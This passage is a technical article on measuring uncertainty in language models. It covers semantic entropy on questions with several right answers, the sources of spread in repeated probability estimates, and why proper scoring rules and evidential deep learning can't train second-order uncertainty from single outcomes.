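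Most tests of these methods use questions with a single right answer. The true distribution then assigns that answer probability 1, so the epistemic error is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to it.

High entropy now guarantees a large error, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much of it to any one answer, including the right one. With two possible answers and an entropy of 1 bit, the right answer must have a probability of 0.5, so the error is 1 bit.

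Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee. If a model puts at least 90% probability on one answer, its error is at most 0.15 bits when that answer is right and at least 3.3 bits when it is wrong. A model with a low average error therefore can't make many of these confident mistakes. For example, if its average error over all questions is 0.3 bits, and it puts at least 90% on one answer for 80% of them, then at most 0.3/(0.8 × 3.3), or about 11%, of those confident answers can be wrong.

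So semantic entropy's good results on such questions follow partly from arithmetic. The second guarantee also depends on the average. It isn't useful for a subject on which the model is often confidently wrong, and it can't be used to tell which confident answers are wrong.

### Testing questions with several right answers

To see what happens without these guarantees, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a true distribution over those answers. They adapted two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, into MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553. They reworded each question to call for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

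They estimated the true distributions from English Wikipedia. For each possible answer, they searched about 65 million short passages for those containing both the answer and a keyword from the question. A language model then checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gave an estimated distribution of 67% and 33%. They discarded a question if one of its answers had no passages.

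The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers drew 30 answers per question and tested how well each method ranked questions by epistemic error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, served as the comparison with one right answer per question. Semantic entropy scored as follows:

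| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Performance also fell sharply for the other methods, including those that used the models' internal activity or compared different models. On the questions with the most varied answers, many methods ranked the errors backwards.

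The contrast was greater in larger models. Semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\* between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often can't produce any of the correct answers and their guesses vary widely, so high entropy still goes with high error for them. If this pattern holds for today's much larger models, sampling would be least informative on open questions for the models that have the most knowledge, but the study didn't test this.

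The abstract describes performance on these questions as near-random, which is fair for MAQA\* but too strong for AmbigQA\*. When the researchers instead used semantic entropy to classify Gemma's error as above or below a fixed threshold, it scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on AmbigQA\*. They attribute this to the many AmbigQA\* questions with one dominant answer.

### Are word counts the truth?

The experiment depends on its true distributions being right, and there is reason to doubt them. When a model is asked to name a component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct every time, so no chance process determines how often "heat" is the right answer. Wikipedia's passages split 35%, 36% and 29% among the three, but a model that always outputs "heat" hasn't made a mistake.

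The "heat" model still counts as badly mistaken under this scoring. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to answers that never appear in a model's samples, which gives the "heat" model an error of about 2.7 bits. A floor of 0.001 would raise the error to 4.9 bits. This case isn't rare, because the instruction-tuned models gave a single answer to most questions. As Wagner and Abend argued about coin flips, putting all the probability on one answer can be the ideal response to a request for one answer.

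Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions in two other large text collections, and the methods still failed when they added random noise to the counts. These checks show only that the counts are repeatable. The argument for treating the counts as true is that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies.

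A test with a different definition of error gave a milder result. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, also started from MAQA and used the same three instruction-tuned models. They wrote 539 questions with one right answer and 539 related questions with several, and accepted any valid answer as correct. They measured how much accuracy improved when they discarded the answers with the highest estimated uncertainty, on a scale where 0 matches random discarding and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy's score went from 0.611 on single-answer questions to 0.640 on multiple-answer questions for Llama, from 0.533 to 0.530 for Qwen, and from 0.605 to 0.484 for Gemma.

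For two of the three models, semantic entropy was no worse at catching wrong answers when a question had several right ones. A likely reason is that a model that knows the subject spreads its answers over a few valid options, while one that doesn't spreads them more widely. But Goloburda and colleagues found that methods generally worked best on questions with one right answer. The score for another method, semantic density, fell from 0.741 to 0.528 for Llama.

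When a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, its samples can agree closely and hide the ambiguity. In one test, researchers removed a key detail from each single-answer question, so that a sensible reply would ask for it. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time.

Even TriviaQA contains ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) puts their share at about 16%. It also cites the original MAQA paper, which found that entropy and consistency remained robust when questions had several answers. Whether sampling methods fail in practice therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error, but the proof doesn't, because it applies to any true distribution, however it is obtained.

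Simulation offers a cleaner source of true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial worlds in which the researchers set every rule, including one where companies default on their debts. A model sees example memos with their outcomes, then estimates the probability of the outcome for a new memo. The memo leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, but the researchers can calculate the exact probability given what it includes, which is 12.3% for one healthcare company. They can therefore calculate the model's epistemic error exactly, without counting passages. Because the worlds are invented, success in them may not carry over to questions about the real one.

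### An error is not the same as a doubt

Knowing the exact true probabilities would let us measure a model's error, but not how unsure it is of its estimates. For example, two people might each give a coin a 50% chance of heads. The first takes her coin from the box of trick coins and happens to get a fair one. Her epistemic error is zero, though she has good reason to doubt her estimate. The second buys a two-headed coin from a trusted dealer who swears it is fair, so he has no doubt about his estimate, but his epistemic error is 1 bit.

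The distribution of sampled answers therefore determines neither the true distribution, which is a fact about the world, nor the model's second-order uncertainty, which concerns how the model would respond to evidence. Tomov and colleagues' proof concerns the first limitation, and the settled and divided models illustrate the second.

Suppose the biases of many coins follow the Beta distribution that a gambler uses for them. Her average epistemic error over those coins then equals the mutual information between the bias and a flip. Similarly, a language model with accurate second-order uncertainty could predict its average epistemic error, though not its error in any one case.

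### Are these methods just clustering?

In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty methods for language models have the same flaw as clustering algorithms, because they measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another and never check them against the facts. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without knowing what the groups should be, so the groups can be tidy and still correspond to nothing real. Similarly, a model that repeats the same false answer gets a score that suggests it knows the answer.

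This description fits semantic entropy, which sorts answers into groups, and methods that graph the similarities between answers and estimate how many clusters the graph contains. It does not apply to token-level entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on correct and incorrect answers.

The argument is weaker for P(True), a method that shows a model its own answer and measures the probability that it calls the answer true. Chen and colleagues plot the model's internal states and find that high and low scores occupy different regions. But the model computes the score from those states, so very different scores have to come from different states. The plot would look much the same even if the model were making a real judgement about the facts.

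Chen and colleagues' own comparison of methods is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the methods are "philosophically identical". They took the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each method, then divided the number of questions that two methods had in common by the number that appeared in either set. The result for semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.08, while two random selections would give about 0.05. This low overlap does show that the scores are unreliable, as Chen and colleagues argue. But it doesn't disprove their claim that the methods are identical, because different clustering algorithms can also give different results on the same data.

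The most interesting objection they consider is that an uncertainty score should measure belief. If a model firmly believes something false, a good score should indicate high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. They reply that a score used for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge scores by this standard when they report AUROC. This reply is persuasive for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. But in making it, they concede that belief is separate and worth measuring, and repeated samples don't fully measure that either.

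Their practical advice is sound for detecting errors. They want researchers to report how many wrong answers a method catches when it falsely flags fewer than one in a thousand right ones. That would expose methods that do well on average by catching easy mistakes but miss the confident ones. They also want to train and test scores against verifiable facts. This would help with a model that is consistently wrong, but it wouldn't distinguish a justified 50% from one that reflects ignorance, as the X-ray example showed.

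### What could break the deadlock

More samples of the same kind can't close either gap, so any solution has to bring in something else. Some kinds of extra information are about the world:

- Labels can show which past answers were correct. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, use a small separate model to estimate whether another model's answer is right, without access to its internals.
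- Labels can also show which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used them to treat ambiguous and clear questions differently when predicting errors, and improved some methods by more than 10 points on a 100-point version of the scale that Goloburda and colleagues used. Samples are a poor substitute for the labels. In one test, semantic entropy detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54.
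- Several independent answers to the same question can show whether its true probabilities are close to 50% or split between extremes.

Others are about the model:

- Two answers from a single run, with the same view behind both, would separate the settled model from the divided one.
- Internal activity may reveal differences that the final answers hide. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* uses a model's weights and gradients, which describe how its output would change if training had left it with slightly different weights.
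- Other models can supply alternative distributions to compare, although they may share the same mistakes.
- A model can write a probability or a range, which is useful only if the number depends on what the model knows.
- New evidence in the prompt shows directly how far an estimate moves.

Each of these needs an assumption that sampling alone does not. Correctness labels, for example, help only if new questions resemble the old ones.

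## What does the spread of repeated estimates measure?

Suppose a user asks a model in five separate conversations for the chance that a bill will pass, and gets 55%, 60%, 65%, 60% and 70%. The variation among these numbers, called the report spread, is easy to measure. Firm and shaky beliefs can produce identical reports, just as they can produce identical answers, so the spread may not show how much the model doubts its estimate, although many people would read it that way. The spread also depends on factors unrelated to the bill.

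### What goes into one report

Psychologists who study test scores treat each score as a stable part plus several kinds of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this approach to language models, with terms for the question, the wording, the temperature, the model, their interactions, and the noise between repeated calls. For one question put to one model at one temperature, a simpler version will do:

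report = μ + w + g + s

The central value μ is the average report over all reasonable wordings and all runs. The wording effect w is the same for every run of a given prompt. The path effect g comes from the reasoning that the model writes before its number, which may dwell on the bill's sponsors in one run and its opponents in another. The last term, s, is the randomness left when the software draws the number itself. If the three effects are independent, their variances add:

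Var(report) = Var(w) + Var(g) + Var(s)

The first term is the variance between prompts, and the other two make up the variance within a prompt. Repeating one prompt measures only the variance within it, because w never changes. To separate g from s, an experimenter would have to hold one run's reasoning fixed and resample the final number several times.

Doubt about the bill has no separate term here. It can enter through the reasoning path, but it doesn't have to. Suppose two models have exactly the beliefs of Pearl's football fan, whose estimates across eight combinations of circumstances averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.078. In each run, the first model picks one combination at random, in proportion to how likely it is, and reports the estimate for that combination. Its reports have a standard deviation of 0.078, so their spread equals its second-order uncertainty. The second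 model weighs all eight combinations in every run and reports 0.53 each time, so its spread is zero, even though it has the same doubts and reasons more carefully.

### Temperature and phrasing

As with semantic entropy, a user can change the spread just by changing the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model writes "50%" with probability 0.6, and "40%" and "60%" with probability 0.2 each. The standard deviation of its estimates is 6.3 percentage points. It falls to 4.3 points at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.3 at temperature 2.

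At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the spread should vanish. Messing notes that this hides the variation without removing the underlying uncertainty. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that the setting with the most consistent answers may be the least representative of how people normally use a model. Even zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to nine percentage points. Conversely, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that some services store a response and return it whenever the same query arrives, which would make any model look perfectly stable.

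Phrasing is a separate source of spread. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* argues that two prompts containing the same facts should lead to the same probability, so any difference between them is measurement error. A change of wording may move a model's estimate more when the model is less sure of it, in which case Var(w), the variance across wordings, would partly reflect doubt. But a prompt that pushes a model towards round numbers may do so as much for a fair coin as for a bill's chance of passing, and that spread would not reflect doubt.

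### The analogy with multiple imputation

Statisticians have a method for combining variation between estimates with the uncertainty inside each one. In multiple imputation, they fill the gaps in an incomplete dataset several times with random plausible values and run the same analysis on each completed version. Each analysis produces an estimate and a variance for that estimate. Donald Rubin's rule combines m of them:

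T = U + (1 + 1/m)B

Here U is the average of the variances from the analyses, B is the variance among the m estimates, and T is the total variance. B comes from the missing data. U measures the uncertainty that would remain if no data were missing, such as the uncertainty from a small sample. The extra B/m accounts for having only m completed datasets.

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, compares this with sampling a language model repeatedly. A model that lacks a relevant fact has to fill it in implicitly, and may do so differently on each run, so the variation among its answers plays the part of B. Ordinary repeated sampling supplies nothing for U, and van Buuren therefore doesn't estimate T.

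The five reports on the bill show how much that could leave out. Their average is 0.62 and their variance, B, is 0.00325, which is a standard deviation of 0.057. Suppose that each run had also stated a standard deviation of 0.15 for its own estimate. Then U is 0.15², or 0.0225, and

T = 0.0225 + 1.2 × 0.00325 = 0.0264

The combined standard deviation is about 0.16, nearly three times the spread alone. Asking the model a thousand times would barely reduce the combined figure, because more runs only improve the estimate of the model's average report, which five runs already give to within about 0.025.

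Several assumptions behind the formula fail for language models:

- In a statistical analysis, U comes from data through a formula with known properties. The model's 0.15 is more generated text, and whether such stated ranges mean anything needs its own evidence.
- B is correct only if the analyst draws the missing values with the right probabilities. A language model's user can change B with the temperature setting.
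- U and B have to cover different things. A statistician calculates U as though the filled-in values were real, but a model that writes 0.15 may already have allowed for the facts it lacks, and adding B would then count that uncertainty twice.
- Every run uses the same trained model, so a mistake common to all the runs adds nothing to B. (Statisticians with a bad imputation method have this problem too.)

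It would therefore be a mistake to treat 0.16 as a measurement of the model's uncertainty.

van Buuren's experiment has good examples of the shared mistakes. He asked GPT-4o mini questions about short passages, ten times each at temperature 0.7, with the passage complete, cut short or removed. The entropy of the answers rose as the passage shrank, as the analogy predicts. But of 400 questions, there were 95 that the model always got right with the full passage and answered with almost no variation without it, and for 41 of those 95 the unvarying answer was wrong. One question was what "AFC" stands for. Without the passage, which was about the Super Bowl, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation" instead of "American Football Conference". That's a fair reading of an ambiguous question, but nothing in the spread hinted that there was another.

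### How much do real estimates vary?

The forecasts in *CFOs Meet LLMs* are among the most stable. GPT-5.4 played a particular company's finance chief and predicted how optimistic, from 0 to 100, that person would say they were about the US economy. Across three calls with the same prompt, its forecasts had an average standard deviation of 2.22 points. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses rather than between repeated calls, but that share also depends on how much the responses differ. The model's scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points across responses. If that had been only 4 points, with the same noise, the share would have been about 59%.

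The prompt also encouraged stable forecasts. It usually included the executive's recent answers, the model's earlier forecasts for the same person, and the statement that "continuity matters". The forecasts explained only about 27% of the variance in the executives' actual answers. Even after the best linear correction, their typical error was about 15 points, roughly seven times the 2.22-point spread between calls. Some of this error comes from people being unpredictable, which no model could remove, but the spread is still far too small to use as a margin of error.

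Other models' answers vary more between runs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) simulated 340 survey respondents with ten runs each on two questions. Differences between respondents accounted for 0.97 or 0.98 of the variance for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Forecasts of real events can vary even more. Researchers usually score them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), single forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search scored 0.152, and the average of ten runs scored 0.142. Averaging m independent runs lowers the expected Brier score by (1 − 1/m) times the variance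 of a single run, so the drop of 0.010 implies a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between runs.

Some of that variation may be meaningful. Averaging improves the Brier score whatever causes the spread, so the improvement doesn't show that the spread is noise. Averaging would also help the model that picks one of the football fan's eight combinations in each run. Some of the inconsistency was not random. Averaging ten runs cut the squared disagreement between forecasts for an event and for its negation by 76%. It would have cut purely random noise by 90%, so part of the disagreement came from how the question was phrased, and more runs of the same prompts would never remove it.

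### Does rewording move the estimate?

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* using Prophet Arena, their collection of forecasting questions from prediction markets. Five models forecast 100 events with the standard prompt, a shorter one, a longer one, and one rewritten by another model. No model's Brier score changed by more than 0.010 between wordings, and the researchers concluded that the models were robust.

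But the average score can stay steady even when the forecasts change, because a new wording could improve some and worsen others. The researchers also scored the average of the four forecasts, so the variance among them can be calculated. For any question, it equals the average score of the separate forecasts minus the score of their average. For GPT-5, the four scores average 0.1615 and the combined forecast scored 0.160. The difference, 0.0015, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout has the largest standard deviation of the five models, about 6 points.

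These values are rough because the published scores have only three decimal places. They may also overstate the effect of wording. When each wording is sampled only once, ordinary sampling noise is counted in the wording component, so *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of prompt sensitivity, treats its own figure for that component as an upper bound. A model whose individual forecasts shift by 4 to 6 points is fairly robust, but that shift is still about as large as the whole spread in the bill example.

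The choice of model can matter far more. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for whole probability distributions, mainly over which of 300 US airports a described traveller might fly to. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. The most probable destinations settled quickly. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, the set of destinations named across runs had almost stopped growing by the third run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the 8-billion-parameter version took 17 runs.

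But Llama models of different sizes recommended different destinations. Their top five matched in fewer than 13% of cases. On a scale where identical distributions score 0, the differences between sizes were 0.36 to 0.50. Changes to the prompt produced smaller differences, 0.13 to 0.33, even though some of them described a different traveller. At most one of these conflicting distributions can match where such travellers really go. Someone who repeated the question to only one of the models would see a stable answer and wouldn't know that the others disagreed.

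### Five estimates in one answer

A user can also request five estimates at once instead of asking five times. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a description of a scene and asked how likely a further statement about it was to be true. The models wrote either a single probability or five, each with a weight for how likely the model thought that estimate was. Jhang also repeated 20 of the items in separate calls. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column converts the gaps to standard deviations, assuming the reports follow a bell curve.

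| Model | Standard deviation within one five-estimate answer | Average gap between two separate single estimates | Implied standard deviation between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.1 | 9.6 | about 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 18.3 | 7.7 | about 6.8 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 7.6 | 2.3 | about 2.0 |

The estimates within one answer varied roughly two to four times as much as those from separate calls. Estimates within an answer aren't independent draws, because the model conditions each one on those before it, and asking for five weighted estimates encourages it to give different numbers. Such a request is close to asking directly for a second-order distribution.

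The format of the request strongly affects the spread. When Jhang asked for five estimates without weights, the spread fell from 15.2 to 6.6 points in GPT-4o mini and from 22.3 to 7.9 in GPT-4.1 mini. Each model had the same information in both cases, so the spread can't measure uncertainty alone.

The spread within an answer may still contain some information. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-6.1-sol and three other configurations, it narrowed by 10 to 18% after the model received a new fact, and it was 6 to 11% wider when the prompt attributed the same fact to "someone". Real doubt should change in the same way. But the changes were under two points, Jhang looked for them only after seeing the main results, and the two small models in the table showed no consistent pattern.

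### Separating the sources

To find out where a spread comes from, an experimenter needs several wordings and several samples of each. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used five wordings and 30 samples per wording for questions about bird flu. That study compared the meanings of written answers, but the same layout works for numbers. The variance among the runs of each wording estimates Var(g) + Var(s). The variance among the averages of the wordings estimates

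Var(w) + (Var(g) + Var(s))/R

where R is the number of runs per wording. Suppose the runs of each wording have a standard deviation of 6 points, and so a variance of 36, and the five averages have a variance of 10. With 30 runs per wording, sampling accounts for 1.2 of the 10, which leaves a wording effect of about 3 points. With three runs per wording, sampling alone would be expected to produce a variance of 12, so there would be no evidence of a wording effect at all.

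The wordings must ask for the same thing, so Messing requires them to keep the task, content, answer format and level of reasoning constant. Instructions on how to think can change the accuracy of the answers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared more than thirty types of prompt and found that one calling for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts significantly worse. Messing also recommends a small pilot before a full study to see which source contributes most of the variance. If most of it comes from wording, another hundred runs of one prompt would add little.

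The gambler's two coins would make a good control. A model should answer 50% for both the well-tested coin and the one from the trick box, so if its spread is the same for both, the spread doesn't measure second-order uncertainty. A wider spread for the trick coin would be some evidence that it does, though the model might only be responding to the word "trick".

The remaining check is whether spread predicts error, which is straightforward to test for quantities such as town populations. For forecasts of events, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that variance across samples tracked the Brier score, though less well among the most uncertain forecasts. The comparison needs a baseline because some questions are harder than others. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) recommends testing spread against ordinary measures of risk, such as past volatility, before treating spread as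 a model's confidence.

The average forecast is a strong baseline for finding likely errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) simulated groups of classifiers and flagged 10% of cases for review, choosing either those where the members disagreed most or those where the average prediction had the highest entropy. Flagging by disagreement caught fewer errors than flagging by entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Errors are most common when the average is close to 50%, but members can disagree widely even when their average is far from 50%.

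So the fair comparison is between forecasts with the same average but different spreads. For probabilities, unlike quantities, even a spread that measured second-order uncertainty perfectly could fail to predict the error. If events given 60% happen 60% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.24, whether the reports behind that 60% were scattered or identical. Likewise, a forecast of 50% scores exactly 0.25 on every flip of either of the gambler's coins. If widely scattered forecasts do score worse than others with the same average, they are less well calibrated, but that doesn't show that they are less firm. The Brier score can't measure firmness when each question has only one outcome.

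## Why does ordinary training not teach a model its second-order uncertainty?

Developers use scores like the Brier score to train models as well as to test them. These scores can't measure firmness, which also limits what a model can learn from them. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, the score it receives on each example. If the loss is the same whatever width the model reports, training can't correct the width.

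### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and she reports q. The Brier score she should expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls a score proper if no report does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

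The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Pretraining a language model uses this score, with each token of the training text as an outcome. Some developers also train models on real forecasting questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* tests one model trained with rewards for accuracy and a good Brier score, and another trained with log loss. Both scores reward a model for reporting honest first-order probabilities.

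### One outcome and two widths

Now suppose that a model reports a Beta distribution for the chance that a bill will pass. Training scores the probability that this distribution gives to the actual outcome, which is the average of p over the distribution:

P(bill passes) = ∫ p · Beta(p; a, b) dp = a/(a + b)

The probability that the bill fails is b/(a + b). Beta(30,20) and Beta(3,2) have standard deviations of 7 and 20 percentage points, but both give the bill a 60% chance of passing, so both have a log loss of 0.74 bits if it passes and 1.32 bits if it fails. If we write m for the mean and s for the total count a + b, the loss depends on m but not on s. Its slope with respect to s is therefore zero, so training moves the mean towards the right value but does not adjust the count.

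Training on more bills wouldn't help, because the total loss is a sum of one term per bill, and each term depends only on a mean. A footnote in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* suggests that unlimited samples would identify the right Beta parameters under this loss, but the paper's own formula contradicts this.

The paper also includes a toy experiment with 30,000 artificial questions. The researchers drew each question's probability from one of three known Beta distributions and then drew a single outcome. They trained one small network on the outcomes alone and another on the outcomes plus simulated human forecasts.

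| True distribution | Learned from outcomes alone | Learned with simulated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(50,10) | Beta(1.4,0.4) | Beta(44.8,9.1) |
| Beta(5,5) | Beta(0.6,0.8) | Beta(4.5,5.0) |
| Beta(10,50) | Beta(0.2,1.2) | Beta(6.7,33.5) |

Trained on outcomes alone, the network got the means roughly right, at 0.78, 0.43 and 0.14, but its counts were 1.8, 1.4 and 1.4 instead of 60, 10 and 60. The simulated forecasts fixed this because they were drawn from the true distribution, 1,000 per question, and so gave the network the widths directly.

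### Would a different loss work?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could reward a model for reporting its second-order beliefs honestly. Let L(R, y) be the loss for a report R when the outcome is y. If the model's actual belief is a distribution over p with mean m, its expected loss on a yes-or-no question is:

average of [p · L(R, yes) + (1 − p) · L(R, no)] = m · L(R, yes) + (1 − m) · L(R, no)

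Only the mean of the belief remains on the right-hand side. Beta(30,20) and Beta(3,2) have the same mean, so a model that believes the first expects the same loss from any given report as a model that believes the second, and the same reports are best for both. No loss can therefore make each model do best by reporting its own distribution and worse by reporting the other's, as strict properness would require.

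The argument applies whatever form the report R takes, including a probability interval or the sentence "I'm very unsure." If training scores a model's reports only against single yes-or-no outcomes, it can't reward the model for reporting "between 20% and 80%" when its 50% estimate is shaky and a narrower range when that estimate is firm. This problem doesn't apply to ranges for quantities such as town populations.

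Bengs and colleagues tried to prove a stronger claim, that a second-order loss can't be proper under either of two conditions. One condition covers losses that strongly penalize narrow distributions. For yes-or-no questions, it implies that some report has a lower loss than another whichever outcome occurs. A model trained to minimize the loss would then never give the worse report, even if that report were the honest one, so the proof works for such questions.

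The other condition covers losses that vary almost continuously with the report and are lower exactly when the report's mean gives the actual outcome a higher probability. The theorem, as stated in the January 2023 version, is wrong for these losses. The Brier score of the mean is a counterexample, because it meets the condition for yes-or-no questions and is still proper, since no report does better than an honest one. The proof needs a report whose mean is below a certain bound, but the bound depends on the report. With the Brier score, the mean would have to be less than half of itself, which is impossible.

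Second-order training still fails despite this error, because a score that treats an honest report no worse than the alternatives gives a model no reason to prefer the honest report to others with the same mean. Bengs and colleagues' explanation also holds, that the loss scores a distribution over probabilities using a single outcome, without access to any probability. They conclude that learning second-order uncertainty has to start from a prior, as the gambler does with her Beta distributions. This can work, but the reported width then depends partly on the choice of prior.

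### When the labels contain no answer

The difficulty also lies in the data. In the X-ray example of Ahdritz and colleagues, the scans given 50% may be truly ambiguous, or they may be an even mix of clear cases that the model can't tell apart. If each scan appears only once in training, with one label, the labels look to the model like flips of a fair coin in both situations, as the answers of the settled and divided models did to an experimenter.

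A different architecture or more labels of the same kind wouldn't help unless the model learned to tell the scans apart. If it found a feature that separated the clear cases, its estimates would move towards 0% and 100%, and the problem would disappear. But the model can't learn from the labels whether such a feature exists.

A second, independent opinion on each scan would help, but Ahdritz and colleagues note that some health outcomes happen only once per patient. Copying the existing label to make a pair doesn't work. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that a model trained on such duplicates recovers only the total uncertainty, not its epistemic part. For the X-rays, the total variance is 0.25 in both situations.

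### Training a network to report a width anyway

Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution, usually a Dirichlet or, for two outcomes, a Beta. This takes much less compute than training several networks and comparing them. But if single outcomes contain no information about the width of the second-order distribution, the widths the network outputs must come from something else.

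*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) divides the losses into two types. One type averages the candidate probabilities and then scores the average, as in the bill calculation, so the width has no effect on the score. When Jürgens and colleagues trained a network 40 times on the same data with different random starting weights, its a and b varied widely.

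Other losses score each candidate probability separately and then average the scores. With the Brier score, y equal to 1 or 0, and v for the variance of the reported distribution, this gives:

average of (p − y)² = (m − y)² + v

Any width now increases the loss, so the report that minimizes the loss has no width, however little evidence the model has. Jürgens and colleagues prove a general version of this result for flexible networks. In their experiment, a and b were still growing after 15,000 passes through the training data.

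To prevent this collapse, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what the network should then converge to with unlimited data. If the true frequency of "yes" for an input is η, the result for several common methods is:

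Beta(1 + η/λ, 1 + (1 − η)/λ)

Suppose that η is 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the network outputs Beta(51,51), which is almost exactly the gambler's belief about her well-tested coin. The developer can raise the standard deviation from 5 to 14 percentage points just by changing λ to 0.1, which makes the network output Beta(6,6). When Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers on larger and larger datasets, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

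The formula also gives a total count of 2 + 1/λ for every input of a familiar kind, so any two such inputs with the same mean should get distributions of the same width. A network trained on many examples of both kinds of coin would report the same distribution for the tested coin and the trick coin.

Jürgens and colleagues also compared the widths with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is trained on new samples of the same size. They estimated this variation using 100 training sets drawn from an artificial process. The evidential widths differed greatly from this variation across a wide range of λ values.

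People who use these methods reasonably defend them on practical grounds. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to users' clicks, accepts that the theory predicts collapse but treats the result as a useful heuristic. The penalty encourages the network to spread its probability over explanations that fit about equally well, and stopping training early prevents the collapse. Jürgens and colleagues concede that many tasks only need inputs ranked by uncertainty, which may explain why the methods do well on them.

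The best-supported use of evidential networks is to detect inputs unlike the training data. Shen and colleagues show that these networks resemble an existing method for this, with large counts for familiar inputs and small ones for unfamiliar inputs. Developers can check this by giving the network unfamiliar inputs, but they can't use single outcomes to check whether it ranks familiar questions by how firm its estimates are. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) also finds that the training signal vanishes for examples on which the network has no evidence, so learning can stall where it would be most useful.

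### Learning the width from human forecasters

People may be able to supply the width that outcomes can't. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduces the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a one-billion-parameter language model with a small added network. It takes a forecasting question and another model's forecast as input, and outputs a weighted mixture of five Beta distributions. The mixture's mean is the revised forecast, and its variance is supposed to be the epistemic uncertainty.

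The training signal has two parts. The first is the log loss on each outcome, which depends only on the mixture's mean. The second compares the whole mixture with a histogram of human forecasts for the same question. The researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from Metaculus, where people post probabilities, and Polymarket, where they trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities.

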